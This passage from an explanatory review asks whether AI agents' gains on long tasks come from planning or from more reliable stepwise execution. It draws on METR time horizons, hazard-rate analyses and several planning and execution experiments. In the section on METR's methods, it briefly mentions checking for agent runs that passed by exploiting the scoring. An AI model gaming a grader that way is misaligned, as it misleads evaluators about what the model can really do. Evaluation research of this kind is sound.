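For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, Zhao's estimates of 1/w ranged from 0.24 to 0.43 when he compared only runs launched at different times. The estimate for GPT-5 was about 0.30, so two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a 74-minute task. All five 95% intervals lay below 1, which points to a rising hazard. In the newer release, only three of the five intervals lay below 1. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 1. He found no evidence for a falling hazard in either release.

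These estimates depend on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. The runs must be independent, and the spread of difficulty must be the same at every task length. Reading w as something that happens during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. If it isn't, a high w might mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. Zhao proposes giving agents shorter and longer versions of the same task, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

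### What happens inside a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports accuracy on individual steps instead of final results. Agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. The accuracy figures average over all runs, so the later one includes agents already working from a mistake. A hazard rate counts only runs that haven't yet failed, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the hazard rises. The last steps of a task may also just be harder.

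*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a less regular pattern in 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks in four classes of length. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on very long ones. Long tasks were about four times the length of short ones, so under a constant hazard the success rate on long tasks would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B fell from 75.8% to 22.2%, below the predicted rate of about 33%, so its hazard seems to have risen. The ten-model average fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, to 50.5% rather than about 34%.

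In the same study, GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. *Beyond pass@1* attributes this to errors that led to further errors. But an agent that fails at the first subtask never gets to most of a long task, so working through the extra length can't have caused the failure. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start, or that their longer instructions were more confusing.

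Steps within a single task can be just as uneven. In experiments on algorithmic puzzles, *LEAD* (2026) found that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. Success then depends less on the total number of steps than on the number of hard ones. *The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, for reasons nobody can yet reliably predict.

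### Small errors that add up

Curves can also have a plateau, where an agent is almost perfect up to some length and then quickly gets worse. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation for this shape that involves no planning, so the end of the plateau isn't necessarily the limit of the agent's planning depth.

Language models rely on attention, a mechanism that decides how much each earlier piece of text should affect the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that a model's attention is always slightly off, so that it takes in a little irrelevant text at each step. On short tasks these small errors are harmless, because the model still outputs the nearest valid token and the error disappears in the rounding. As the text gets longer the errors add up, and once the total crosses a threshold the model picks a wrong token. With some further assumptions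 about how the errors are distributed, accuracy on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ(x) is the gamma function, an integral from zero to infinity, and γ(x, y) is the same integral stopped at y. The ratio is therefore close to 1 when c is small and close to 0 when c is large. The formula's two fitted parameters are r, which measures the noise, and q, which is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.

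One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The prompt gave an explicit rule for working out each move, so the models had nothing to plan. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fitted values were r = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and q = 3.0, which give about 99% accuracy for 58 moves, 61% for 115 and 14% for 231. A constant hazard with the same 61% accuracy at 115 moves would give 78% at 58 moves and 37% at 231. The fitted curve therefore drops much more steeply than pⁿ, even though each move required the same simple calculation.

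Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal and several kinds of arithmetic, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in nearly all cases, whereas a formula with independent errors at each output token did not. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's accuracy was erratic. They suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow a fixed procedure, the formula worked. This supports their explanation and suggests that an irregular curve can be a sign of changing strategy, although the curve doesn't show which strategies the model uses.

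The mechanism is less well supported than the curve. The formula assumes that the typical error grows in proportion to length, but growth with the square root of length fitted the data about as well. The tasks were also repetitive, with a single correct output, and the models received no feedback from an environment. An agent that can run its code and read the error message may remove some of the noise before it accumulates.

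At very long lengths, the accuracy predicted by the formula falls as a power law, so the apparent hazard declines. This one mechanism therefore produces a hazard that first rises and then falls, with no change in how the model works and no differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Which shapes each hypothesis allows

Both hypotheses can produce every shape discussed here:

| Shape | Stepwise execution | Internal planning |
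|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | The agent has the same small chance of a slip at every step | The agent plans well and has the same small chance of a slip in carrying out each step |
| Falling hazard | The suite mixes easy and hard tasks, or the agent picks up useful information as it works | Bad plans fail early and good ones last |
| Rising hazard | Earlier mistakes and irrelevant text build up | The agent's predictions get worse as the task moves away from what it foresaw |
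| Plateau, then a steep drop | Small errors add up until they cross a threshold | Tasks beyond a certain length exceed the agent's planning depth |

A curve can still rule out particular models. A plateau, for instance, rules out a model in which slips are independent and equally likely at every step. But a curve can't rule out either hypothesis, because the two agents in the database migration would have identical success curves if they slipped equally often.

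Better data on when runs fail wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose an agent forgets the change log at command nine and discovers at command 180 that the databases don't match. Anyone who timed the failure would place it near the end, although the decisive mistake came near the beginning. The agent may have made that mistake because it didn't look ahead, or because it looked ahead and mistyped the command.

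The bigger problem is that longer tasks differ from shorter ones in many ways at once. They usually involve more steps, more text to keep track of and harder problems, and often a longer delay between a choice and its consequences. Looking ahead should help most with the delay, so a test of planning has to vary the delay while keeping the number and difficulty of steps fixed.

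## Why do most agent benchmarks fail to tell the two apart?

Most agent benchmarks count how many whole jobs an agent finishes. They don't vary the delay between a choice and its consequences independently of other factors, so better planning and better reliability both result in more finished jobs. METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-known example, and they provide much of the evidence that agents can do long tasks.

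### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are usually about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. The agent gets the same instructions and a scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. METR runs the agent six times on each task, has a program score the results, and checks for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring. It then fits the success curve and reads the time horizon from it.

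In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

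### The November 2026 update

METR's update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the chance of a fatal error is the same throughout a task, this trend would require the number of fatal errors per hour of human work to fall about tenfold each year. Agents could achieve that by planning better, making fewer slips or repairing more of them.

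Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

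In these results, agents do worse where feedback is unclear or slow, which is what we'd expect from either a stepwise agent with uneven training or a planner with uneven knowledge. Developers can use reinforcement learning more easily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so models have probably built up better habits there. Poor planning could also explain the gap, but scoring a philosophical argument doesn't seem to require much planning.

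Other work shows similar unevenness. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). When results vary this much, a benchmark's average score depends heavily on which kinds of work it includes.

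### What the length of a task measures

The time a person needs for a task depends on both the number of steps and how hard each step is, including how hard it is to foresee what will happen later. One person might spend two hours typing two hundred routine commands. Another might spend most of two hours working out what will happen to new orders during a database copy, then type ten commands. METR would count both as two-hour tasks, but only the second requires much planning.

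In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, agents used more steps on tasks that take people longer. They needed 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that were easy for people, but on none of the hard ones. Yet 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of those that were hard for people. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the trouble with easy tasks to the difficulty of seeing and using the screen, so an agent could improve a lot on this benchmark by reading buttons more accurately.

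Even on METR's own software tasks, length leaves much of the variation in agents' success unexplained. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The January changes to the suite also suggest that length doesn't fully capture difficulty. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one, and it suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

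### Is length a single scale?

Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are, on average, about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this flat region in October 2026 by applying item response theory to METR's data. Test designers use this method to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In their main model, the chance p that an AI succeeds at a task in a single run is roughly given by

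log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here α is the ability of the AI, θ is the difficulty of the task, and β sets how strongly difficulty matters. The difficulty in turn depends on the human time T:

θ = f(log₂ T) + ξ + ε

The function f is smooth and never falls as T grows. The term ξ is a difference shared by related tasks, and ε is one specific to a single task. Using METR's logistic curve amounts to assuming that f is a straight line, which is false in the flat region.

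An AI's time horizon is roughly the human time at which f reaches α/β, so a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in horizon where f is nearly flat. Suppose that f rises by 0.1 between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 1.6 between 30 minutes and 7.5 hours, both fifteenfold increases in length. Raising α/β by 0.1 would then move an AI's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, but raising it by another 0.1 would only move the horizon to about 36 minutes. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability, let alone in planning depth.

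Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted each model to most of the task families and tested it on the others. Their two curved models predicted results better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the curved and straight fits are nearly the same, so the flat region matters mainly for the history of the trend. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line on tasks much longer than a day.

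They also found that the ability estimates α, once rescaled, match METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track general ability at these tasks more than task length itself. This makes the chart a better guide to progress than the flat region might suggest, but no better as a test of planning, because a single number for ability rises whether an agent plans better, slips less often or knows more about software.

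One of Nguyen and Fithian's conditions for a valid scale is that a single ability and a single difficulty are enough to describe the results. They assume this without testing it. One test would be to rate each task for the delay between its important choices and their effects, then check whether newer AIs have improved more on high-delay tasks than their general ability predicts. That pattern would be consistent with better planning, though the high-delay tasks would also have to match the others in familiarity and number of steps.

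### Final scores and feedback

Benchmarks usually score only the result. In the database migration, one agent turns on a change log before copying. Another forgets, notices at the end that the databases don't match, and spends an hour finding and adding the missing orders. Both agents pass if the databases match when the scoring program runs. They differ in the order of their actions, which doesn't affect the score.

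Reviewing the finished work more carefully doesn't solve this problem. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. Human review may reveal missing documentation or clumsy code, but a careful reviewer would still find the two migrated databases identical.

The agent that forgot the change log could recover because it got feedback and still had time to act on it. Software tasks offer a lot of feedback, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The agent must remember what it has already tried, but looking ahead won't help much if nobody can foresee the next problem until the last one is fixed. A very long debugging task may therefore require less planning than a ten-minute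 task with one irreversible choice.

### Familiar procedures

An agent can also finish a task by following a procedure it learned in training. Nguyen and Fithian give "train this classifier" as an example of the tasks in METR's suite. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and many tutorials teach the same steps for building one: load the data, set some aside for testing, train the model and check its accuracy. If the agent didn't set data aside early on, the final accuracy check would be misleading. Whoever first worked out the procedure had to anticipate that problem, but an agent can avoid it just by following the steps.

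METR keeps some of its tasks private and uses only providers that agree not to retain data from them. This helps keep the exact tasks out of later training, but the procedures for solving them are still widely available online.

Real work may be less familiar to agents than benchmark tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about why. The employees' tasks could involve more planning, but they could also have vaguer instructions or depend on background knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks don't require.

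### Scaffolds and retries

Some of an agent's apparent foresight may come from its scaffold. If a scaffold includes a checklist with the line "turn on a change log before any long copy", the person who wrote the checklist did the planning. A scaffold that runs tests after every change also catches errors that the model might have missed.

The choice of scaffold affects some scores. METR compared two systems for running its evaluations, Vivaria and Inspect, on the same older tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. METR concluded that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On the new suite, the two systems gave almost the same results, with o3 at 116 and 119 minutes. The effect seems modest in METR's evaluations, but METR was checking whether its new software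 gave consistent results, not whether either system helped agents plan.

Retries can make a larger difference. METR counts all six runs, but some other benchmarks count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Under that rule, GPT-5's score on the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours would rise from about half to about two thirds, even though the model would be no better at planning or at carrying out steps.

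### Too few long tasks

Planning should matter most on long tasks, where an early choice has more time to affect later steps, but benchmarks have fewer long tasks than short ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was this wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the suite. Two agents could differ a great deal in planning depth and still fall within that interval.

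When a model succeeds on nearly everything, the estimate also depends more on how researchers analyze the few failures. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated its estimates, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. In another note, METR (2026) explains that better results on the tasks an agent rarely completes can lower its estimated 80% horizon. So an agent that learned to plan, and as a result completed more of the longest tasks with the same results on the short ones, could get a lower 80% horizon.

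Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, helps, but timing them properly is expensive. Four attempts at a task that takes a working week would use four weeks of skilled labor, even if everyone succeeded.

### YC-Bench

Some benchmarks try to test planning more directly. *YC-Bench* has an agent run a simulated startup for one year, which takes hundreds of turns. The agent must manage employees, choose contracts, and stay profitable as its payroll grows, even though some clients are adversarial and it has only partial information. Of 12 models, each run three times, only three consistently ended with more than their starting capital of 200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with the most, averaging 1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with 1.21 million at one eleventh of the inference cost.

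A good stepwise agent could probably do well on this benchmark. It could keep a list of clients that had caused trouble and refuse to work for them again, take the best-paying contract that its free employees can handle, and never let its cash fall below three months' payroll. None of these rules requires a prediction when the agent applies it. The benchmark's results suggest that such rules would help a lot, since 47% of bankruptcies came from failing to detect adversarial clients. Another cause of failure was taking on too much work at once, which a simple limit might prevent.

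The strongest predictor of success was how much a model used its scratchpad, the only place it could keep information after earlier text dropped out of its input. An agent might write plans there or just record facts, such as "client 14 didn't pay". Researchers would have to read the notes to see which kind was associated with success. Even then, the association might exist only because more capable models are better at both business and note-taking.

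Researchers could use *YC-Bench* to distinguish planning from stepwise execution by saving the simulation just before an important choice and running it twice from there. Suppose the company has 120,000 and spends 20,000 a month, and a client offers a large contract that pays at the end of the fifth month. In both runs, the agent reads that monthly costs will double to 40,000. If they double after three months, the company runs out of money before the client pays. If they double after five months, it still has 20,000 when the payment arrives. An agent that works this out will refuse the contract in the first run and accept it in the second, other things being equal. An agent that only becomes more cautious when it reads about rising costs will make the same choice in both.

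Researchers would need to repeat this with different amounts and dates, so that a memorized rule about how soon costs will rise doesn't give the right answer. They should also run a simple program that follows the stepwise rules above. Its final funds would show how much an agent can earn without planning. Only the choices that the program gets wrong would be useful for detecting planning.

### LongCoT

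*LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of written reasoning, in steps that depend on one another. At release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, although newer models have since replaced both. Because frontier models can do each step on its own, *LongCoT* attributes the failures to limits in long-horizon reasoning.

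But a model can occasionally fail at a step it can usually do. Suppose a problem has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets 99.77% of steps right would solve about 10% of such problems. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, it would solve about 79%, even if it looked no further ahead. The low scores at release are therefore compatible with excellent planning and a small error rate, and a large jump in scores wouldn't be evidence of better planning.

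A stepwise solver could also handle the dependencies between steps in many problems by repeatedly doing any step whose inputs are ready. This would work less well in chess, where choosing a move may require working out the opponent's replies, or in problems where many available steps don't help reach the solution.

Researchers could use this difference by writing pairs of problems that take the same number and kind of steps to answer. In one problem, every available step would contribute to the answer, while in the other, some steps would look just as useful but lead to a dead end much later. A model that looks ahead should avoid more of the dead ends than a model that takes whichever step is ready. Researchers could count these choices even when a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

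They could also measure how often a model gets each step right when given the correct inputs, and use these rates to predict its score on the whole problem. If the actual score were much lower, the model might be choosing a bad route, or irrelevant text might be building up as Raju and Netrapalli describe. Giving the model the correct route would help separate these explanations, because the model would then only have to carry out the steps.

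## What happens when the plan is supplied or feedback is withheld?

Testers can remove the need to plan by putting a correct plan in the agent's instructions. They run the agent on the same tasks with and without the plan and compare the results. If success rises a lot with the plan, the agent was probably failing to find one itself. If success barely rises, the agent either knew a workable plan already or makes too many mistakes for a plan to help.

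To compare models this way, let q be the chance that an agent finds a workable route by itself, and e the chance that it carries out a correct route without a fatal mistake. If the two are independent,

success alone = q · e

success with the plan = e

Dividing success alone by success with the plan then gives q. Suppose an older model succeeds on 18% of tasks alone and on 45% with the plan. Its successor succeeds on 36% alone, which could have come about in two ways:

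| Model | Success alone | Success with the plan | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 18% | 45% | 0.4 |
| Successor, if it finds routes better | 36% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Successor, if it carries them out better | 36% | 90% | 0.4 |

The ratio is more reliable than the size of the rise. If only execution improves, the rise from having the plan grows from 27 percentage points to 54, which makes the successor look worse at planning even though q hasn't changed.

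But q covers any way of arriving at the right steps, including habit. In the database migration, a plan that mentions the change log helps neither an agent that foresaw the problem nor one that turns on the log out of habit. A higher q could therefore mean better planning or better habits. A gain that appears only in e gives little reason to think that planning improved, so this test can support the execution explanation more easily than the planning one.

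### When agents don't follow the plan

The arithmetic also assumes that the agent uses the plan it receives. *SANA* (2026) checked this in agents that answer questions from very large collections of data. Given an ideal plan, the small model gpt-5.4-nano followed it fully or mostly in only 28.1% of runs, compared with 19.0% at baseline. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* points out that agents can also depart from plans they wrote themselves. If success rises only slightly, the agent may have ignored the plan, so testers have to read the record of its actions as well as the score.

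Removing a plan doesn't isolate internal planning any better than supplying one. *From Plan to Action* (2026) compared software agents given a standard bug-fixing plan with agents given an altered plan or none. Some models did notably worse without the standard plan, but DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. Agents without a plan still followed parts of the standard one, presumably because they had learned it in training. With a shortened plan, some agents fixed bugs that they had failed to fix with the full one, mainly because the full plan required them to write a test that reproduced the bug and they couldn't write a good one.

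Testers can instead score the plan before the agent carries it out. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) does this with a language model as the judge, and treats good plans followed by poor results as a sign that execution is the bottleneck. On algorithmic puzzles, execution seems to be the main problem. *LEAD* cites a study by Shojaee and colleagues in which models did little better when the prompt explained how to solve the puzzle. It also cites a reply showing that the same models could write a program that solved it.

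### A task with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues built a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (37) and "bread" (−12), the correct answers are 37 and 25. The words supply the plan, and the model can't look ahead because it doesn't know the next word.

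The first models tested were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, none of which were allowed to reason in writing. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

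Larger models lasted for many more turns. They couldn't have done so by planning better, and they didn't need to know more, since the smaller models could already do a single turn. This is good evidence that better execution alone can let a model complete longer tasks, though it doesn't show how much of the progress on real tasks comes from execution.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop didn't come from one wrong total making all the later ones wrong. They considered two other explanations: the growing length of the text, and the model's own mistakes in it.

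A model's accuracy may fall during a long task because of the task's length or because the model sees its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length does some harm. It fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. Models learn in training to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers probably continues with more of them.

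Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. So scale largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning starts only after a model's first mistake, so it can't explain that mistake. It matters more on tasks where an agent can continue after an early error, because the error makes every later step more likely to fail.

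### What thinking changes

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason in writing before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Another is that the input left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they handled each turn afresh. Removing older turns from the input also helped a model that didn't reason in writing, but only because the latest total contains everything needed for the next turn.

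Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their available text sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Written reasoning improved accuracy in this task even though the later steps were unknown, so it must have helped with the current step. This weakens a common argument for planning, which is that models complete longer tasks when they reason in writing because they use the extra text to work out later steps.

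Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, followed by Claude-4 Sonnet (432), Grok 4 (384) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (120). Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

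A network could in principle learn to add a long list of numbers in parallel, which would make this version of the test easy. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. Without written reasoning, none of the models could multiply even two matrices.

Later work suggests that the difficulty of each step matters as well as the number of steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same family of Qwen3 models on a counter that went up by one each turn. The models kept count over lengths at which they fail to keep the running total, since the running total requires a lookup and a two-digit addition every turn.

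*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tests current agents on long command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six segments, these rates fell to 47% and 16%. The paper compares this with the compounding described by Sinha and colleagues, but the agents also had to choose their own steps. The better model may have made fewer execution errors or chosen better steps, and either explanation would fit these figures.

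Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They caution that it is hard to judge objectively which steps were correct in such tasks. Their count included overlong or illogical plans that followed earlier errors, so some of these failures were also planning failures.

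### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report the longest run of this kind in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length, and made every move correctly.

The system called the model separately for each move. Each call gave it the current position of the disks, the previous move and a complete method for finding the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the method was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. The call included no other history, so old mistakes and a growing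 text couldn't confuse the model.

Meyerson and colleagues made each step more reliable by voting. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With an error rate of one in a thousand steps, a single pass through the puzzle would almost certainly fail, but voting with a required lead of three votes would raise the chance of a perfect solution to about 99.9%. With an error rate of one in a hundred steps, the same voting rule would succeed about 34% of the time, and requiring a lead of four votes would raise that to about 99%.

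Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were unusually difficult, and one needed 18 votes.

The system also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding suspicious responses mainly helped by reducing the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

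The prompt supplies a policy that the model can apply without predicting anything. The result therefore shows that a system can complete a million dependent steps by stepwise execution, so completing a long task is not by itself evidence of planning.

This experiment doesn't show that an agent could complete the task without being given the method. People did the planning before the run by working out a rule that always leads to the solution and dividing the task into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution rather than the ability to devise strategies. In most real jobs, nobody can supply such a rule, so the agent would have to find one or manage without it.

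### Steps that voting can't fix

*LEAD* used much the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n colored pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained a full solution strategy. The model o4-mini, with voting on each isolated move, soon failed:

| Pieces per side | Moves | Isolated moves with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
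| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

A method that handled a million moves in one puzzle mostly failed at 168 moves in another. At that size, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of the moves, and voting makes a wrong choice on such moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer about 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead only about 2%. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't detect an earlier mistake.

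Most of the trouble was in updating the board, not choosing the move. On the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a piece when it wrote a long row of red pieces. Other models had trouble with different steps, so a step's difficulty depends partly on the model.

LEAD first gets several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. Cutting these sequences to the minimum length needed for voting reduced success with 13 pieces per side from 76% to 28%. Success fell to 0% when LEAD no longer combined predictions from different starting positions.

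This makes it harder to separate planning from execution. The strategy was in the prompt, so any gain should count as better execution, yet writing out later moves helped the model get the present one right. Those later moves may expose a mistake in the board as a contradiction, in time for the model to correct it. If so, a gain in e could include some lookahead used to check the work, even though the agent has no route left to find.

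### Writing the whole plan first

Testers can also let the agent find its own route but vary when it must commit to one. In one condition, the agent writes the complete plan before acting. In the other, it acts one step at a time and can see the results. One might expect a planner to do reasonably well in both conditions, and a stepwise agent to depend on seeing the results.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared these conditions on 50 tasks. Some were classic puzzles about stacking blocks or delivering packages, and others involved assigning traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds. The LLMs read a description in ordinary language, while a hidden formal model determined whether each action was possible and whether the goal had been reached. Forty of the tasks were solvable, and their shortest solutions ranged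 from 2 to 63 actions.

They tested four older models without special training in long reasoning, using six ways of prompting for a full plan and three designs for an acting agent. This came to 1,800 runs. The percentages below are for the solvable tasks:

| Model | Full plan, plain prompt | Full plan, best prompt | Acting, best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
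| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Every model did worse when it could act and observe than when it wrote a full plan from the task description. This is striking because an acting agent could also have written a full plan in its reasoning and then carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this would succeed at least as often, provided the agent had enough calls left. A ten-action task would need 15 calls, and the agent had 30. The tasks themselves therefore can't explain the difference.

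The statistical evidence is stronger for this difference than for the effects of prompting. The 95% intervals for GPT-4o's best results were 65–90% with a full plan and 25–55% when acting. When asked to reason step by step before writing its plan, GPT-4o solved nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed one it had otherwise solved (p = 0.02). But neither this nor any other difference between prompts or agent designs remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks, a difference between two prompts had to be at least 25 percentage points to remain significant. Each combination ran only once on each task.

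The agents in the acting condition rarely used the available feedback. After an action, the environment confirmed only that the action had taken place. The agent had to ask to see the new state, and it did so before 7.3% of actions. About two thirds of runs on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an impossible action, which stopped the run immediately. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a more lenient rule would have favored the acting agents.

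The study mostly compared writing all the actions in advance with choosing them one at a time without checking their results. The study suggests that the acting agents committed to each action too confidently, before they had a complete plan. This behavior looks like stepwise execution, although the same models could often produce a complete working plan when they had to. The acting agents also had to fetch the task description with separate calls, and some may have started without reading enough of it. Models trained to reason at length might behave differently.

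Ten further tasks had no solution, and the models recognized this in only 32 of 360 runs. An agent that checked whether its actions could reach the goal should recognize this more often. But the models declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs, so they may have had a general bias against giving up.

### Why needing feedback isn't proof

Suppose another agent shows the expected pattern, succeeding with feedback and failing without it. It may be executing stepwise, but a planner could also fail without feedback for at least three reasons.

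An agent may lack the information it needs to plan. It cannot foresee how the tables in an unfamiliar database are laid out, so a plan written before looking will contain guesses. Testers can avoid this by fully describing the starting state and the effects of every action, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did.

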